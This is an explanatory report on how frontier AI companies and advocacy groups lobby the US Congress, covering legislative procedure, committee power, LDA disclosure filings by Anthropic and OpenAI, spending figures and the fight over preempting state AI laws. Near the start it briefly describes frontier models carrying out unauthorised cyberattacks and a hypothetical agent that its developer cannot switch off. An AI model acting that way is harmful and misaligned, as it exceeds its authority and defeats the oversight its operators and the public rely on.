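# Frontier AI lobbying in Congress and the committees that handle AI risk

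## How do bills and lobbying work in Congress?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, companies that sell the chips those systems run on, and groups that want the systems restrained all lobby the United States Congress. Much of their disagreement concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Which models meet that definition changes as AI improves, making it awkward to use in a statute, so bills often define frontier models by the amount of computation developers used to train them.

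Many of these bills stem from concern about catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI, for example through help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. One such case would be an AI agent that breaks into a power grid's computers without instruction and that its developer can't switch off. Nothing like that has happened, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and that some lawmakers want certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" for use in a breach.

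Other leading proposals would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and make developers report incidents. Members haven't agreed on whether such a law should also preempt, or override, state law. For a company that faces a growing number of state AI statutes, preemption is arguably the most valuable clause a federal bill could contain, though small changes in wording can alter how much it helps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a House bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than its own requirements, and companies would still have to obey stricter ones.

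### A Congress about to change hands

Congress has two chambers, and neither can make law alone. The House of Representatives has 435 members, who serve two-year terms. The Senate has 100 members, two from each state, who serve six-year terms.

In the elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress from President Donald Trump's Republicans. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) reports that a recount in Minnesota gave the Democrats their 260th House seat on 3 December, against 173 for the Republicans (articles from November give the Democrats 258 or 259). Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December. *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* (CNA) makes Republicans the favourites in both, so the most likely final count is 260 to 175. In the Senate, the Democrats will have 56 seats to the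 Republicans' 44. *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (The Rio Times, 2026) notes that the 56 include two independents who vote with the Democrats.

The handover comes at noon on Sunday 3 January 2027, when the old terms end under the 20th Amendment and the new Congress convenes. Until then, Republicans chair the committees and control the floor in both chambers. Trump remains President afterwards and can veto bills. A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it, so sponsors of any AI bill unfinished on 3 January will have to start again.

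### From introduction to the President's desk

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the standard path for a bill and warns that many bills don't follow it.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Its number begins with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and sponsors often introduce matching versions in both. For example, the MATCH Act, one of several pending bills on chip exports, is S. 4281 and H.R. 8170. Each chamber then assigns its bill to one or more committees, a step called referral, under its rules on which committee handles which subject.

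At this point the committee's chair can stop the bill by doing nothing, without holding a vote or giving a reason. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider in detail, and the chair picks the few that get formal attention.

If the chair wants to advance a bill, the committee may choose to hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and advocacy groups testify and members question them. The markup matters more. At this meeting, the committee amends the bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber. The chair normally chooses the text for the markup, which can be a new draft instead of the bill a member introduced. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the result, which suggests that much of the bargaining happens beforehand. Some committees let a subcommittee, a smaller panel with a narrower subject, hold the first hearing and markup, but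 only the full committee can send the bill to the chamber.

The majority party's leaders then largely decide which bills reach the House floor. They bring up most of these bills under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. With every member present that is 290 votes, so the new Democratic majority would need about 30 Republicans. For bills that can't attract that much support, the leaders turn to the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee proposes terms of debate for each bill and usually limits amendments to a list fixed in advance. The bill can then pass by a simple majority, so a united majority party can pass nearly anything its leaders schedule.

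In the Senate, the majority leader typically proposes which bill to take up and can keep a bill waiting indefinitely by not proposing it. On most questions, no rule lets a simple majority end debate, so opponents can filibuster by extending debate, or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. The Senate can limit debate through a process called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two days of session later, and if 60 senators agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain. This means 41 senators who withhold their votes can block a bill that 59 support. They usually have two chances to do so, because in modern practice the Senate needs 60 votes both to begin considering a contested bill and to end debate on it.

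Republicans will have 44 Senate seats in January. They could lose three of their own votes and still block a bill, while Democrats voting together would need four Republicans to pass one. Budget measures and nominations don't need 60 votes. The Senate could also change the 60-vote requirement. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) explains that a simple majority can in effect override the Senate's rules, and the Senate did something similar for nominations in 2013, 2017 and 2025. But Greene finds the Democrats divided on the change. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, deflected a question about it on 1 December, according to *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026). For now, it seems safest to assume that a frontier AI law needs votes from both parties.

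A bill that passes one chamber goes to the other, where it can face the same obstacles. The second chamber usually accepts the text unchanged. Otherwise, the two chambers trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both chambers who negotiate a compromise. Those members come mainly from the committees that handled the bill, so a committee chair who shaped it early may also get to shape the final text.

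The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance means 290 representatives and 67 senators. A united Democratic party would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Overrides are rare. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes Trump as saying after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us." He added that he was open to good ideas. The Associated Press describes him as bristling at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

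### Committees, caucuses and oversight

The path above goes through standing committees, the permanent panels that each chamber's rules authorize to consider bills on set subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) counts 20 of them in the House and 16 in the Senate, with 174 subcommittees between them. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often because the subject cuts across existing committees' jurisdictions. Many select committees can investigate but can't send bills to the floor, though the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence works much like a standing committee. Joint committees draw members from both chambers, and the four permanent ones carry out studies or housekeeping tasks. Democrats haven't settled whether AI should get its own new committee.

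An informal caucus is a group of members with a shared interest and no formal power over bills. In November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A standing committee still has to take up any bill they draft.

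Most standing committees write authorisations, which are laws that create a programme, set its duties and recommend how much to spend on it. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees draft the separate bills that supply the money. For example, an authorising committee could write a law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, to examine every frontier model before release. CAISI would still be unable to do this if the appropriators gave it no money for testers. A group that wants such testing therefore has to secure both the legal requirement and the funding, while an opponent might settle for keeping the budget small.

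Committees also conduct oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) describes this as reviewing and monitoring the executive branch, but committees also question private companies. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee publicly questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, about an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which lawmakers feared could have helped advanced chips reach China. In November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May, though none had shipped by then.

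The mildest investigative tool is a letter asking for answers or documents. Robert Garcia, the Democrat who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, has already sent 12 notices asking recipients to preserve documents, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026), though their subjects range well beyond AI. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Chairs can open an inquiry without a floor vote, but the House will set their subpoena powers in the rules it adopts on 3 January. Because investigations need neither 60 senators nor a presidential signature, they are the part of the Democrats' AI agenda that the party can most easily pursue alone, and a company may care about them as much as about any bill. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside counsel before Huang testified.

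### Bills that must pass

Because a bill can fail at so many points, sponsors of a modest measure often stop trying to pass it alone and attach it to a "must-pass" bill, one that Congress can't easily abandon. Spending bills are the clearest example. The current stopgap spending law runs out on 11 December, and The Rio Times' *What Happens Next After the US Midterms* (2026) explains that parts of the government shut down without a replacement. Another example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed for more than sixty years in a row.

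Attaching a measure to the defence bill makes it easier to pass. The measure no longer needs its own floor time. Senators who would filibuster it as a separate bill have to decide whether to hold up the whole defence bill to stop it, and the President, who can't veto single clauses, faces the same choice. Senate amendments also generally don't have to concern the subject of the bill, although House amendments do unless the terms of debate waive the requirement.

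Supporters of tighter chip export controls are trying to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. Members have circulated revised language from four bills, including the MATCH Act. Under another of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, China could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. Both Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have said they support adding chip restrictions. Their support is useful because leaders and senior committee members negotiate much of the final text privately, and they can add or drop provisions at that stage.

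### What lobbyists do

In this report, lobbying means direct contact with members of Congress, their staff or executive branch officials to influence what government does. Some lobbyists work for a single company or advocacy group, while others work for firms with many clients. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires them to register and to report their activity every quarter.

Lobbyists do much of their work in meetings, where they often hand over written proposals. A lobbyist who objects to a reporting duty in a bill will usually bring replacement wording, such as a longer deadline or a narrower definition of "incident". Members' offices and the chambers' own lawyers still have to turn proposals into legislative language, and only a member can introduce them, but a usable draft saves time for a busy office. Advocates for regulation also offer written proposals, though more general ones.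 Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that calls for mandatory incident reporting, AI liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Lobbyists also supply information, such as what a rule would cost, how a model works, or which senators are wavering. AI companies have an advantage because they know more about their own systems than outsiders do, and a committee that can't test a claim about a model has to decide whose account to trust. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

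Lobbyists often get more from helping members who already agree with them than from trying to persuade opponents. They can offer arguments for a markup, a list of supportive organisations or a possible co-sponsor from the other party. Public campaigns put pressure on the same members through their voters. A group called Irreplaceable has just begun a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development.

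Many of these contacts are with staff. Members divide their days among several committees, the floor and their constituents, while committee staff spend much of their time drafting and assessing proposals. Staff gather views in informal briefings as well as at hearings. A chair's aides matter most because they prepare the text that the chair will bring to a markup. Persuading one aide might be enough to remove a clause shortly before that text becomes public, but removing it afterward takes a majority of the committee.

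## How much of frontier AI lobbying goes to Congress?

Congress probably receives a large part of frontier AI lobbying, but public records don't show the exact share. In the recent disclosure forms examined below, Anthropic and OpenAI both list the House and the Senate under every subject, and on some subjects they list nobody else. But each form gives only one total for all federal lobbying, with no breakdown by the body contacted. The law also counts contacts with Congress more completely than contacts with agencies, so Congress would look prominent even if a company split its time evenly between Congress and agencies.

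### What the companies spend

Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. The latest, due on 20 October 2026, cover July to September. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports lobbying spending of $2.15 million by Nvidia, $2.11 million by Anthropic and $1.53 million by OpenAI, each company's highest quarterly total so far.

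Both AI developers spent little on lobbying at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. For OpenAI, the anonymous website Ithildin lists $260,000 in the last quarter of 2023, then $340,000, $480,000, $430,000 and $510,000 in the four quarters of 2024. The site's anonymity is a reason for some caution, but its figures fit the rest of the record. Its quarterly figures add up to its total of about $5.01 million through 2025 only if OpenAI spent $890,000 in the final quarter of 2025, which is the amount OpenAI reported.

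| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April–June 2025 | about $1 million or less | $620,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.0 million | $920,000 |
| October–December 2025 | about $1 million or less | $890,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
| July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

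The figures for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 come from Fortune (2026), those for the third quarter of 2025 from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 from Quartz (2026). Ithildin is the only source for OpenAI's $620,000. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, puts Anthropic's largest quarter of 2025 only slightly above $1 million. The two upper limits for Anthropic follow from that figure.

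Over the latest year, Anthropic roughly doubled its quarterly spending and OpenAI raised its spending by about two-thirds. Three larger technology companies still spent more in the second quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Based on the growth rate reported in Infobae, Nvidia spent about $1.4 million, less than Anthropic.

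Anthropic and OpenAI are quickly closing the gap with Meta in lobbying spending. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, three times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together. A year later, Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), and the ratio had dropped to 1.6. These ratios don't compare spending on AI alone, because Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on digital taxes, trade, privacy and content moderation, and their reports give no separate total for AI. Anthropic's total is a closer measure of AI lobbying because AI is its whole business, though it also includes subjects not closely related to frontier safety.

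*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the latest quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three amounts above add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the LDA's. That explanation is wrong or at least incomplete, because each company's method is already reflected in the figure it reports and can't change what the three reported figures add up to.

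It seems more likely that POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from these companies. These fees are large enough to affect the totals. Legis1, which tracks congressional data, attributes $3.92 million of Anthropic's $4.94 million in lobbying since March 2023 to in-house work and $1.02 million to outside firms. But under House and Senate guidance, an organisation should include its payments to outside firms in its own total. Adding the two may therefore count some money twice, so the companies' own figures are safer to compare.

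Groups that want tighter rules also spend money on lobbying and file under the same law, among them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight too. It is therefore not literally true that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO. He may still be right that industry spends far more, but his remark doesn't compare the two sides' filings. The filings are also hard to compare, because many nonprofits can report under a separate tax-law definition of lobbying that leaves out much of their work in the executive branch.

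### One Anthropic filing, field by field

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, a good example of these records, covers the company's lobbying on its own behalf. Outside firms that lobby for Anthropic file separate reports. Anthony Cimino, one of the company's lobbyists, signed the report on 20 July, the day it was due.

Anthropic spent $1.97 million this quarter. The form requires only a good-faith estimate of the amount, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A box beside the amount shows the accounting method. In its report for the previous quarter, Anthropic (2026) chose method A, which uses the LDA's own definitions.

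The rest of the form divides the lobbying by subject, using three-letter issue codes. Anthropic used seven codes. For each, it listed specific issues, the bodies its lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists involved. It listed both the House and the Senate under all seven.

| Issue code | What Anthropic listed | Bodies besides both chambers | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | Full list of subjects and bills | White House, Commerce, Treasury | 7 |
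| SCI (science and technology) | The same full list | White House, Commerce, Treasury | 7 |
| DEF (defence) | A shorter list on security and exports | White House, Commerce, Treasury | 7 |
| LBR (labour) | AI and the workforce, three bills | White House | 5 |
| HCR (health) | AI in health care | None | 3 |
| ENG (energy) | Energy infrastructure for AI | None | 3 |
| CSP (consumer issues) | Two bills on AI and children | None | 2 |

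The full list under the first two codes contains nine general subjects, one regulation, twelve numbered bills and a few other measures, including the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Judging by their titles and stated subjects, ten of the twelve numbered bills concern chip exports, children's safety online, jobs or military AI. Two of these ten, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, are among the export bills that supporters hope to attach to the NDAA. Anthropic's lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act also covered distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

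The entries closest to catastrophic risk are much vaguer. Anthropic listed AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", AI "Oversight", and a heading that combines reliability, cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security. Its lobbyists could have spent the quarter asking for mandatory tests before release, or for something else that fits these headings. So the filing doesn't show how much of the $1.97 million was spent on catastrophic risk, or how much was spent lobbying Congress.

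Some of the listed subjects are mainly for the executive branch to decide. One is an AI chip export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports. Another is Defense Department procurement, including "supply chain risk" and the department's acceptable use policy. Anthropic calls the department DOW, for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for it.

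Anthropic doesn't, however, list the Defense Department among the bodies it contacted. Its lobbyists may have raised procurement only with Congress and the White House. They may also have dealt with defence officials whom the LDA doesn't cover, or other employees may have done so, or the exchanges may have fallen under one of the law's exemptions. The report doesn't show which. Anthropic's report for January to March also lists defence procurement, but only the House, the Senate and the White House as bodies contacted.

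### OpenAI's filing says less

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 describes $890,000 of lobbying in a few words. The whole entry under the computer industry code is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The entries under the other two codes, for copyright and for science and technology, are just as short. OpenAI named no bills, so there is no way to trace its lobbying to the committees that held particular bills.

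OpenAI's list of the bodies it lobbied resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI listed both chambers of Congress under all three issue codes, the White House under two, and the Commerce and Labor Departments under one. On copyright, it listed only Congress.

By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's filings gave more detail. According to UA.News, the subjects included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, mechanisms for AI safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Antitrust protection matters for safety because competing developers might otherwise worry that warning each other about a dangerous model could look like collusion. OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments, and the Small Business Administration, but the filings again don't show how much effort went to each.

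OpenAI's 2025 filing has a gap like the one in Anthropic's. Ithildin, citing the researcher Jack Poulson, lists a $3.5 million agreement that OpenAI signed with US Cyber Command, part of the Defense Department, on 16 October 2025. OpenAI's report for that quarter doesn't mention the department. OpenAI may still have reported everything the law requires. For example, the talks may have ended before October or taken place with contracting staff below the level that the law covers. But a company can do significant business with an agency that doesn't appear on its lobbying form.

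### What the law leaves out

Section 1604 of title 2 of the US Code sets out what quarterly lobbying reports must contain. For each issue area, an organisation must list the specific issues, with bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", and the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted. It must also give a single estimate of its lobbying expenses for the quarter. The section doesn't require the names of committees or members, the number of meetings, or the hours spent on each body. A report that lists the Senate and the White House therefore doesn't have to show how the lobbying was divided between them.

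Bill numbers partly solve this problem. Anyone can look up which committee received the MATCH Act and guess that Anthropic's lobbyists spoke to its members or staff. But the lobbyists may instead have spoken to party leaders, or to the members negotiating the NDAA. The more a bill depends on being attached to another bill, the less reliable the guess is.

Section 1602 defines a covered official, meaning someone whose contacts with lobbyists fall under the law. In Congress, the definition covers members and the employees of their offices, of committees, of party leaders and of some caucuses, which is nearly everyone involved in policy. In the executive branch, it covers the President, the Vice President and everyone in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff. In the departments, it covers only senior appointees, generals and admirals, and political staff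 in confidential or policy-making posts, so most career officials are excluded.

If a lobbyist emails a junior House aide to propose a narrower testing requirement, that is a lobbying contact. The same email to a career scientist at CAISI normally isn't, even though the scientist may help design the tests. Emails to most of the career staff who process chip licences at BIS don't normally count either. A company could therefore work closely with both agencies and still file a form that shows mostly lobbying of Congress.

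This asymmetry doesn't extend to the White House, where junior staff also count. The forms are therefore a better guide to whether a company lobbies both Congress and the White House than to whether it lobbies both Congress and the agencies. An agency's absence from the forms isn't evidence that the company ignored it.

The law also defines a lobbyist narrowly, as a person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Few chief executives would meet the second condition. The form asks which bodies the company's lobbyists contacted, so if a chief executive meets the President or talks privately with a senator, the White House or the Senate might not be listed, though the cost of the lobbying belongs in the total. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia took part in the White House accord on self-regulation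 in September, but their companies' forms can't show how much influence such meetings had.

Several kinds of communication don't count as lobbying contacts whoever makes them:

- testimony to a congressional committee, and written material for the record of its hearing;
- comments that respond to an agency's published request, or that a company files in a public proceeding;
- written answers to a covered official's request for specific information;
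- anything that a subpoena or similar legal demand compels;
- speeches, articles and advertising aimed at the public.

The first exemption hides some effort aimed at Congress, and the second hides some aimed at agencies. Formal comments may take weeks of legal and technical work and be a company's most detailed statement on an export rule, but the company doesn't have to list the agency on its form because of them. According to Infobae, the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. The companies' answers could affect how the agency treats them, but under the subpoena exemption they aren't lobbying contacts. It's hard to say whether the exemptions hide more lobbying of Congress or of the executive branch. The limits on covered officials more clearly hide lobbying of the executive branch, because they leave out far more of the departments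 than of Congress.

Companies report state lobbying under each state's own rules, and federal campaign spending appears mainly in reports to the Federal Election Commission. LDA reports alone therefore can't show that frontier AI companies concentrate on Congress rather than on states or elections. Nvidia's figures differ slightly because they use the tax definition available to businesses, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public on legislation but covers fewer federal executive officials than the LDA does. Part of Nvidia's $2.15 million could therefore have gone to lobbying states, and the total may include nothing spent on lobbying the career officials who handle its licences.

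### Counting lobbyists instead of dollars

Several groups have tried to measure AI lobbying more broadly. In *Generative Influence* (2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen searched five years of lobbying data for reports that mention AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. It found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on these subjects in 2025.

That figure shows how widely interest in AI has spread, but it is a poor measure of lobbying on frontier models. It counts a carmaker's lobbyist who asked about driverless vehicles the same as one who spent the year on rules for OpenAI's newest system. The search also doesn't separate lobbyists who worked mostly on AI from those who listed it among many other issues.

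Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending. OpenAI reported about $3 million for its own lobbying that year, so even if the two figures overlap, this one frontier developer accounts for only a small part of the market. The $130 million total also includes lobbying on AI other than frontier AI and lobbying of federal bodies other than Congress.

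Two other counts cover fewer companies. Fortune reported that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns on money in politics, counted 324 in the second quarter.

Comparing the 307 lobbyists with the 535 members of Congress is misleading as evidence of whom the lobbyists contact. Some of them contact the White House and agencies, and the 307 work on many subjects besides AI. Dividing 307 by the number of White House officials wouldn't show that lobbying concentrates there either.

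A more useful study would count how often each body appears across all filings from AI clients. It would have to remove duplicates, since Anthropic repeated an identical list under two codes, and read the specific issues to separate frontier AI from the rest. It would still measure how widely companies lobby, not how hard, but it could compare AI companies with other industries.

### How strong is the case for concentration?

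The three filings described above allow such a count on a very small scale. Anthropic's reports for the first two quarters of 2026 and OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 together contain 13 entries by issue code.

| Body | Entries that list it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 13 |
| Senate | 13 |
| White House | 9 |
| Commerce Department | 4 |
| Treasury Department | 3 |
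| Labor Department | 1 |

Four entries list Congress alone, and none lists the executive branch alone. This is good evidence that both companies regularly lobby Congress across everything they disclose. It's weaker evidence that they favour Congress over the White House, since those four entries concern health care, energy, children's safety and copyright. Both companies lobbied both branches under the issue codes that contain most of their security and general AI policy subjects.

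This is even weaker evidence about agencies, because the law covers so few of their officials. Three filings from two companies are also a small sample. Most LDA filers in any industry probably list both chambers, so an AI company that does the same may just be following normal lobbying practice.

Even so, Congress is probably the target of more of these companies' registered lobbying than any other federal institution. Anthropic listed far more bills than executive actions, and on some subjects its lobbyists reported no contact outside Congress. The three lobbyists it added in early 2026 had all worked in Congress. But this doesn't show that most of the money is spent on lobbying Congress, and an estimate such as 70% or 80% would be a guess. There is even less evidence about the companies' whole political effort, which also includes state lobbying, elections and the many exchanges with agencies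 that are never reported on an LDA form.

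## Why lobby Congress rather than the White House, agencies or states?

The main reason to lobby Congress is that only a federal statute can override state AI laws nationwide, give an agency new powers over frontier models, and stay in force after the President who signed it leaves office. But Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law. Since mid-2025, the White House, the Commerce Department and the states have made most of the decisions that directly changed what frontier developers were allowed or required to do.

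### What only Congress can do

An executive order lasts only as long as the sitting President wants it to. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed one that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, in his first week back in office, without a vote in Congress. Repealing a statute takes another statute, so the obstacles that make an AI bill hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal.

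Not everyone wants lasting rules, though. A company that expects a friendly White House for the next two years may prefer an executive order, which it can help rewrite, to a law it can't get repealed.

No federal agency has general authority over frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and BIS can restrict exports, but neither can require every developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government early access to new models, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that it expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or permit requirements. This voluntary approach was partly a political choice, since Biden had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report to the government. Still, a permanent testing requirement would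 be much safer from legal challenge if Congress enacted it.

Similarly, the Commerce Department set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it, both times without legislation, and a future commerce secretary could shrink it just as easily. Congress could write its duties into law. A House draft from June 2026 would do this for existing federal AI programmes, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

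The argument for lobbying Congress is weaker for liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. States already have their own liability laws, which their legislatures can change for AI. But only Congress can set one rule for the whole country, either to protect developers from some lawsuits or to make sure victims can sue in every state.

Congress has its clearest advantage in preemption, because it can list exactly which state laws a statute displaces. An agency's regulations can also override state law, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency. A President has no separate power to cancel state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts at preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency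 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC wants the state laws to survive, but Trump conceded much the same point when he wrote in a December 2025 order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard.

### The fight over preemption

Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Provisions in such a bill have to affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to federal money. His version used $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that wanted a share would have had to leave AI largely unregulated.

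Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. OpenAI and Google argued that a mix of state laws would leave companies unsure of their legal obligations. Anthropic opposed the moratorium because it thought regulation was too urgent to wait for Congress, according to the Washington Examiner.

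The industry was divided over the moratorium, and the other opponents had strong ties to the senators' states. The legal blog Inside Privacy lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents. Axios (2025) reports that some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

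Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, but she abandoned the deal within days. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his provision once it was clearly going to lose. The failure of even a compromise five-year version with exemptions is better evidence of how weak his position was. The two sponsors weren't against a federal law, but they objected to preempting state rules before Congress had anything to replace them with. MeriTalk quotes Blackburn as saying Congress couldn't block state protections "until" it had passed its own laws on children's safety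 and privacy. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work on a national framework.

Later in 2025, supporters tried to add limits on state AI laws to the NDAA, but that failed too, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). Preemption was a poor candidate for a must-pass bill because nearly the whole Senate had just opposed it. Lobbying reports don't show which side each company took at this stage.

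### Trump's order and the framework that followed

On 11 December 2025, with Congress unwilling to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order couldn't preempt those laws by itself, so it directed agencies to use their existing powers.

| Body | Its task under the order | What followed |
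|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | The department joined a suit against Colorado in April 2026 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 | No list by late April |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | No rules by late April |
| FTC | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | A proposed statement in July 2026 |
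| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Its deadline depended on the Commerce list |

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) attributes some of the delay to the difficulty of the work, because agencies had little time to develop new policies that could survive in court.

The Colorado case shows both the weakness and the strength of this approach. Elon Musk's xAI had sued over a state law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law the order named. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's press statement didn't mention the new task force and that its complaint didn't mention the law's effects on other states. A win would therefore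 have done little to establish whether the executive branch can override state AI laws in general.

Colorado replaced the law before there was a ruling. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder version that mainly requires companies to give notice. EPIC complained that this removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they weren't the only pressure, since Colorado had already delayed the original law in 2025. Even so, xAI got relief from the old law without any help from Congress.

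The FTC's proposal is narrower. The commission voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC can't preempt state law. Courts would make the final decision, and an agency's policy statement doesn't bind them as clear statutory language would.

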